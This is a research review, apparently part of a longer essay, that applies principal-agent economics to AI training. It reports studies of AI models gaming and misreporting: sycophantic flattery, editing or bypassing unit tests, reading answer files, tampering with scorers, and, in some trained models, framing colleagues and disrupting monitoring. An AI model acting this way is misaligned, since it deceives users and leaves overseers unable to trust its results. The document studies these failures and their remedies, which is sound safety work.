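Raters reward what they can see and check in the time they have. Suppose making an answer correct raises its chance of approval by 20 percentage points, while making it more persuasive raises it by 40. If the developer cares only about correctness, then f = (1, 0) and g is proportional to (1, 2), as in the earlier gaming example. The angle between them is 63°. If raters have time to check properly, the two effects might be 60 and 20 points, which reduces the angle to 18°.

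Raters may also reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and used a regression to find which features predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

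Length is another feature that raters can see at a glance. Wen and colleagues cite work by Singhal and co-authors (2023) on a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. A language model trained on this reward wrote longer answers of lower quality.

Agreement is not always a fault, since a user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons:

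| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often, but not always, strongest where the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The distortion therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do.

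These small differences may matter because training could amplify them, as in the earlier calculation. If a reward model learned the odds in the first row exactly, and two answers differed only in how much they agreed, training at λ = 0.1 would raise the more agreeable answer's share of responses from 50% to about 97%. With the odds in the last row, its share would rise to 73%. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this is not a forecast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the comparisons.

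### Does approval rise without correctness?

Wen and colleagues ran the closest test of what happens when a model is rewarded for approval instead of the outcome. They trained one language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare correctness with approval before and after RLHF.

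For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five people then judged answers to the questions, and 10 students judged the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of a model they were judging. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved.

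| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers tasks that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were. In the second row, the evaluators' error rate after the model's training was higher than the 50% expected from guessing. They put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on programs afterwards.

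The trained models made their mistakes harder to see. They invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same task passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the error.

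Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose far less than it did after training on the proxy. This comparison is better evidence of a causal effect than the rise in approval alone because it changes the reward.

However, the question-answering experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but had almost no way to reward it for being correct.

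Chandna and colleagues repeated the first of the three settings with a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but restored the missing-information problem, accuracy again stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so their result does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

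The reply from Wen's team appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that truncation is common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long document. On this defence, the original experiment tests an extreme case, in which g for correctness is close to zero, and the repeat tests a case where the judge can check. Neither experiment shows how much information the judges of commercial chatbots have.

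The programming result is less vulnerable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward in that setting came from tests chosen to resemble human checking, not from human approval itself.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy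 in check.

Even a minor signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.2 points for each unit of flattery, while user ratings add 1 point. If user ratings have 10% of the total weight and the primary signal has the rest, each unit of flattery lowers the total reward by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 points. If user ratings have 20%, each unit raises it by 0.04 points, so training begins to encourage flattery.

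OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it shared a weakness with the signal OpenAI had just added to training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

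OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

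The case shows that a model can do well in user trials and still have to be withdrawn by its developer. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the thumbs ratings.

### Do users prefer flattering answers?

Some experiments have found that people trust and prefer sycophantic answers even when these affect their judgement. In Cheng and co-authors' study of personal conflicts, sycophantic AI made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarises this work but reports a more limited preference for sycophantic answers.

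Researchers used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, one mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic and one with no added instructions. They first asked each version factual questions and repeatedly challenged its answers. The version that prioritised accuracy scored 81.9%, the one with no added instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

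Users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of their final emails also did not differ significantly. With about 50 people per version in each study, small differences could have gone unnoticed.

A developer who followed these ratings would move away from the accurate version, but would have little reason to make the ordinary version more flattering. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic. In one test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version. The accurate version was also instructed to point out problems in users' reasoning, so users may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy.

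### How much sycophancy comes from training on approval?

Finding that a chatbot is sycophantic does not show that training it for approval made it so. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier research often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training method or both had increased the behaviour. Comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training gives better evidence.

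In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for three small families of open models. Developers typically train a base model to predict text, fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it on preferences. The table gives sycophancy scores immediately before and after the preference stage, and higher scores are worse.

| Model | Drops correct answers under pressure | Agrees with users' opinions | Protects users' self-image |
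|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on opinions for OLMo 3, came from a final training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, not approval.

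These results do not rule out an effect of approval. Much of the fine-tuning material was written by other AI models that had already been trained on preferences, so the fine-tuned models may have picked up the effects of approval indirectly. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training data were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity.

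Studies of sycophancy disagree partly because they use the word both for shifting towards a suggested answer and for giving up a correct answer when challenged. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even the base models shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But they usually kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than its base model.

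Later training uses both example answers and preferences, which can have opposite effects. In Tülu 3, the version fine-tuned on examples gave way most often, and preference training reduced this tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at each stage.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of the reward directly by training copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against different AI judges. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they instructed one judge to emphasise it and another to emphasise its opposite. The judge for social harmony, for example, was instructed to reward answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

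After 1,000 training steps, models trained to please the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the second kind and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the first two grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, and the first kind led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. This is good evidence that rewarding approval can cause sycophancy, but the judges were AI systems, and the researchers had picked values likely to show an effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

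The training method may help explain why small biases grow. It compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences between their scores by the spread of those scores. If a judge gives two answers 0.50 and 0.51 because one is slightly more agreeable, the method favours the agreeable answer almost as strongly as if the scores were 0 and 1.

### How sycophantic are recent models?

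Recent models vary widely in how often they fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages containing claims the researchers had labelled in advance, and found failure rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The lowest rates were among Anthropic's Claude models, which shows that developers can nearly eliminate the behaviour on this test. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results do not cover the leading models of autumn 2026.

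Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o Mini. The models received no further training, so the increase came from context rather than from a reward. The profiles described invented people, and memory in real products may be less complete than these profiles.

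Sycophancy scores also depend on how researchers measure them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's score changes substantially when the user phrases a belief as a question instead of an assertion. Yao and colleagues add that a model may change its answers less often because later training has made it more confident, even if it gives the user's opinion as much weight as before. Such a model would score better on many sycophancy tests but would also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

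## What do coding and tool-using agents learn when the reward is a passed check?

Developers also train AI systems on tasks that a program can check. In coding, the check is usually a set of unit tests, each of which runs part of the finished code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Systems trained this way include coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run programs and use other tools over many steps.

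An automatic check removes the errors of human raters. Flattery and clever arguments don't help a program pass a test, and the reward has little noise because the same code usually gets the same result each time. But the check can still be distorted, because tests cover only part of what the code should do. The agent may also be able to exploit the check itself, for example by changing a test or finding the expected answers.

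Neglect means not doing the work that the tests don't cover. Tampering means raising the score by interfering with the check or getting hold of its answers. Suppose an agent can work on the tested features, work on the untested ones, or tamper, and only the first two have value, so f = (1, 1, 0). If tampering is impossible, g = (1, 0, 0), and by the earlier cos²θ formula the best reward achieves half of the first-best surplus. If a unit of effort spent tampering raises the score as much as one spent on the tested features, g = (1, 0, 1) and the share falls to a quarter. If it raises the score twice as much, g = (1, 0, 2) and the share is a tenth. More tests would reduce neglect but would not prevent tampering.

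### Work that the tests do not cover

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured neglect by showing agents one set of tests and scoring their work on another. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating system core of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check that the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering one at a time, while a hidden test uses both in a single request. The specification requires the features to work together, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

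The agents passed almost all of the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. It was at most 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for some programs over 25,000 lines.

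Less thorough testing may explain part of this growth. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, although the long programs were about nine times the size. Features can interact in more ways as a program grows, so a fixed number of tests covers a smaller share of the possible failures. Wang and Huang predicted a similar effect for agents with more tools. But code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

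Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because the gap measures how far the visible tests overstate the quality of the code, whatever the cause. Some cases were plainly gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they lacked the skill to make the features work together. An honest programmer might also get each part of an operating system working and then fail to combine them.

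### Tampering with the check

Tampering is easier to recognise than neglect, though researchers usually have to read the agent's work to find it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on software and AI research tasks. Some models altered the scoring code or obtained the answers that the scorer used. METR focused on OpenAI's o3 and found reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections, but over 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked at some point in every run.

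The difference might be because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different supporting software for them, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. METR's methods for finding suspicious runs missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

This behaviour is not always due to the model misunderstanding what the user wanted. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did follow the user's intention. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, such as to solve it as intended or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times, but the instructions had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences,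 o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. The comparison still suggests that the people followed rules the task didn't state, like the worker in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example who walks around the vase.

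The models in these evaluations received no reward for their scores. METR infers that they had learned to cheat during training, on tasks similar to its own. Reports from developers make this more plausible. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) cites a report by DeepSeek that agents looked for answers through unintended routes during its production training. According to *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

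### Tests that contradict the task

An agent that passes a test may have done the work or cheated, and it can take a lot of reading to tell which. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem with tasks that no honest solution could pass. Its authors used a language model to change the tests for problems from two established coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the specification. In the one-off version, one test expects the wrong result, while in the conflicting version, two tests expect different results from the same code.

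Each version contains 349 SWE-bench tasks, which are based on bugs in real software projects, and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which are shorter algorithmic problems. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that the original correct solution failed the altered tests. They told the agents to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any pass therefore means the agent violated its instructions.

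GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- **Instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92% of cases under looser instructions but in 1% under the strictest ones. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%.
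- **An honest way out.** When agents could end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Repeated attempts.** Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%.

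An impossible task is an extreme case in the economic model because honest work cannot produce a pass and only gaming raises the proxy. Cheating rates on impossible tasks therefore do not show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of originally easy problems than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent must understand a complicated program even to cheat on it.

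A pass also doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. Phan and colleagues object that an agent may treat contradictory tests as broken and openly repair them. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that matched a faulty test and justified this as keeping the program compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation.

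### Do current models still cheat?

Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, tested nine recent agents on tasks that seemed possible to do honestly. Each task made clear in common-sense terms that the agent should do its own work, but contained a clue to a way to cheat. In one, the agent had to use what a photograph showed to work out where it was taken, while a file on the computer gave the location. The researchers counted any attempt to read the file as cheating, but not merely noticing the clue.

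The overall score weights ten task categories equally. One of them is sycophancy, which the researchers measured by how far an agent moved its estimates towards the user's views. The table shows cheating rates, in per cent, for five of the nine agents.

| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 10 | 46 |
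| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 15 | 78 |

The same agent could be honest in one category and cheat almost every time in another, so a developer who tested GPT-6 Sol only on software engineering would have badly misjudged it. Telling agents not to cheat, or to submit their own work, could reduce cheating substantially but did not end it. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then read them in its next action.

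Cheating rates also depend on how the researchers word and design each task. Changing one sentence in a chess task sharply reduced cheating. A low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the researchers had planted.

Luo and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, audited 3,810 passing runs on existing benchmarks. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating had affected, or was meant to affect, its score. They put passes that resulted from a weak check, without such evidence, in a separate category. Language models made the judgements. To test these, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the models' labels matched theirs on all 31.

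On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose over several generations of models, from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most violations relied on a few recurring weaknesses, especially access to the correct solution in a project's stored history.

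An agent that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from an audit of passes. This explains little of the fall in the violation rate, because Fable 5's rate was 67% on the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed. However, the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to project histories, so the figures do not measure each model's honesty.

Both studies found no gaming by GPT-6 Astra in software engineering, but it tried to cheat in 90% of the mathematical research tasks. Its good record on software repairs therefore does not show that it has stopped gaming in general. Its developers may have dealt with a familiar shortcut, though neither study tested this explanation.

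In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### When gaming spoils the measurement

Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a system can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software, and the estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

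| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have succeeded honestly in any of the four runs, while counting it as success assumes it could have done so in all of them. Dropping the runs assumes the model would have done as well in them as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck. Dropping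 them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Any cheating METR failed to notice would make even the lowest estimate too high.

METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that this did not change its conclusions.

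A principal often uses the same kind of score both to reward an agent and to decide how far to trust it, so gaming the score can undermine both. A fall in detected cheating can mean that agents cheat less or that they hide it better. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The fall that Luo and colleagues observed could in principle have either cause.

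### Does gaming spread to other misconduct?

A system that learns to game a check may start to misbehave on tasks where no check rewards misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and co-authors (2025) at Anthropic gave language models information about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests, a result called emergent misalignment. Reading the synthetic documents did not by itself increase misbehaviour, which suggests that the later training caused it.

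Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic has not released its models or full training methods. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore built a version with four open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used programming-contest problems and deliberately left three ways to cheat.

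In one setting, the prompt described the hacks but asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them in most versions of the training. In the other setting, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the hacks, and left the hacks out of the prompt. Both OLMo models learned to use the hacks, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Without a hint in the prompt, the GPT-OSS models may have tried the hacks too rarely for training to reinforce the behaviour.

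The researchers then gave the models six tests of misconduct, including one of whether a model would frame a colleague and one of whether it would disrupt monitoring. The table gives the rates for the four runs in which models learned from the documents how to cheat.

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
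| OLMo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| OLMo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| OLMo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the effect came from one test, framing a colleague, whose 65% rate in the first run accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the average. To find out how much of the misconduct came from gaming, Golechha and colleagues compared these models with copies trained the same way but without the opportunity to cheat. The larger OLMo model was significantly worse than its copy. The evidence for the smaller one was weaker because its copy had also become slightly worse.

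Other results were inconsistent. Training on the documents alone made two of the four models misbehave more, even before they had practised cheating. MacDiarmid and co-authors had not found this effect. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, all four models learned to cheat. Three then misbehaved significantly more than both the original models and the copies that could not cheat, while GPT-OSS-120B misbehaved significantly less.

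These experiments were artificial in important ways. The researchers told the models how to cheat and deliberately made the tasks vulnerable. Golechha and colleagues also used the documents undiluted, whereas such material would normally be mixed with a huge amount of other text. They argue that descriptions of reward hacking could easily enter ordinary training data, or may already have. Their results show that learning to game a check can lead to other misconduct, but not that it usually does.

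Models that learn mild gaming may also go on to tamper with their reward. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment by Denison and co-authors (2024), who trained language models on tasks that were easy to game. In more complex settings, those models sometimes altered their own reward function and tried to avoid detection.

### Can the economic model represent the spread?

The economic models hold the agent's preferences fixed. A bonus changes what the worker does because it changes what pays, and the worker goes back to the earlier choice if the bonus ends. In Golechha and colleagues' tests, nobody rewarded a model for framing a colleague, and doing so did not help it pass a coding test, so a worker with fixed preferences would have had no reason to start.

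Training can produce this result if two behaviours depend on the same part of a model. As a simple illustration, suppose

gaming = w + u

framing = w + v

where w, u and v are internal numbers that start at zero. Training rewards only gaming, so it raises w and u by equal amounts and leaves v alone. By the time gaming has risen by 1 unit, w has risen by ½, and so has framing, although framing earned nothing.

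Holmström and Milgrom's equations can reproduce this pattern by treating the two behaviours as complements, with C₁₂/C₂₂ = −½. In their model, a complement that the principal values is a reason to strengthen the reward, but the second behaviour here is harmful, so the principal has a reason to weaken it. A developer who looked only at the coding tasks would miss this harm and set the reward strength b too high.

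The mathematics is similar, but C₁₂ describes how one task makes another easier or harder for a worker, whereas for a trained model it would describe how the model's parameters connect two behaviours. Developers do not know this connection in advance. It seems to differ between models, since the same flawed reward had different effects on OLMo and GPT-OSS. It may also depend on how a model interprets its own gaming of the reward, in which case changing the training instructions could weaken the connection.

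The new behaviour also persists after training ends, when no reward is available. An economist could describe this as a change in preferences and add a rule for how rewards change them. Standard economic models have no such rule, so they can help explain why an agent games a check, but they do not predict how gaming it will change the agent's behaviour elsewhere. The tests also do not show that an AI model has acquired a desire to do harm. Training may instead have strengthened a habit, as in Turner's argument about reward.

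## What can a principal do about it?

The simplest response to a distorted proxy is to reward it less. A low b gives a worker less reason to game the measure, but also less reason to do the real work that raises it. An employer can drop the reward entirely and pay a fixed wage only if the worker has other reasons to do the job well. Developers weaken the reward's effect with a KL penalty or by ending training early, both of which keep the model closer to its earlier behaviour.

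### Weaker rewards and early stopping

In the earlier example of training in rounds, stopping early had the same effect as lowering b, because the model learned real work and gaming at the same rate. If gaming takes longer to learn, stopping early works better than lowering b. Take f = (1, 0), g = (1, 2) and b = 1 again, and suppose each round closes half of the remaining gap for real work but only a tenth for gaming. After two rounds the model does 0.75 units of real work and 0.38 of gaming. If the harm from departing from usual behaviour grows with the square of the departure, as in the earlier derivation, this result is worth 0.40. Lowering b and training to the end achieves at most 0.10, because a lower b reduces both activities in proportion.

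Knowing when to stop is difficult because the proxy keeps rising. For the largest model in the science test in *Rubric Dropout*, the decline began near step 200 of 600 and was visible only in a stronger judge's scores. That judge cost about 20 times as much as the one used in training, so a developer could afford it for occasional checks but not for every answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a cheaper signal for when to stop training. They have the model answer with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. In four training runs, this signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores of a panel of three leading models, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores. The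 training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when to stop.

Stopping late made a model trained with a weak grader worse on an independent medical benchmark. The model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, so they could not tell how much the best stopping point varies by chance.

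Choosing the strength of a penalty, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, raises the same difficulty as choosing when to stop.

### Measures whose errors cancel

A better measure can reduce gaming without reducing real work. Suppose f = (1, 0) and the principal has two measures, (1, 2) and (1, −2). One might be a judge who overrates long answers and the other a judge who overrates short ones. Either measure alone achieves a fifth of the first-best surplus, but their average is

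½(1, 2) + ½(1, −2) = (1, 0)

which matches f exactly. The weights need not be perfect. Giving 60% of the weight to the first measure and 40% to the second produces (1, 0.4), which still achieves 86% of the first-best surplus.

Averaging does not remove an error that the measures share. If two measures are (1, 3) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 1), which achieves only half of the first-best surplus. Adding judges with the same error would not increase that surplus.

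A measure that captures only gaming can also help. The measure (0, 1) is at right angles to f and so useless as a reward, but subtracting it twice from (1, 2) leaves (1, 0), which doesn't reward gaming. In the same way, a length penalty can improve a score that favours long answers, even though length alone can't be used to judge quality.

Developers apply averaging by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation and did better than single reward models. Ensembles worked best when their members went through pretraining, the long first stage of training, separately and from different random starting points. Those whose members differed only in the final stage helped less. Even the best ensembles did not eliminate gaming, because all their reward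 models made similar errors.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges reveals only the errors that differ between them. If every judge overrates confident answers, they will agree and all be wrong. But an error that raises the score of every answer to a question by the same amount is harmless, because it does not change which answer scores highest.

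*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an ensemble of judges that failed. During training, several models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first. With more training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

### Detailed rubrics and stronger graders

A rubric-based reward can go wrong because the grading model misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems by training models to answer medical and science questions.

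One study measured grading errors as the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong grader made far fewer of these errors, but it was substantially more expensive to run.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but both graders made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or offered a related idea in place of the required one. Combining them would therefore probably not cancel much of the error.

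Accurate grading also cannot fix a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

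The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or things it should avoid. A model can raise its score under these rubrics by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a model with more balanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

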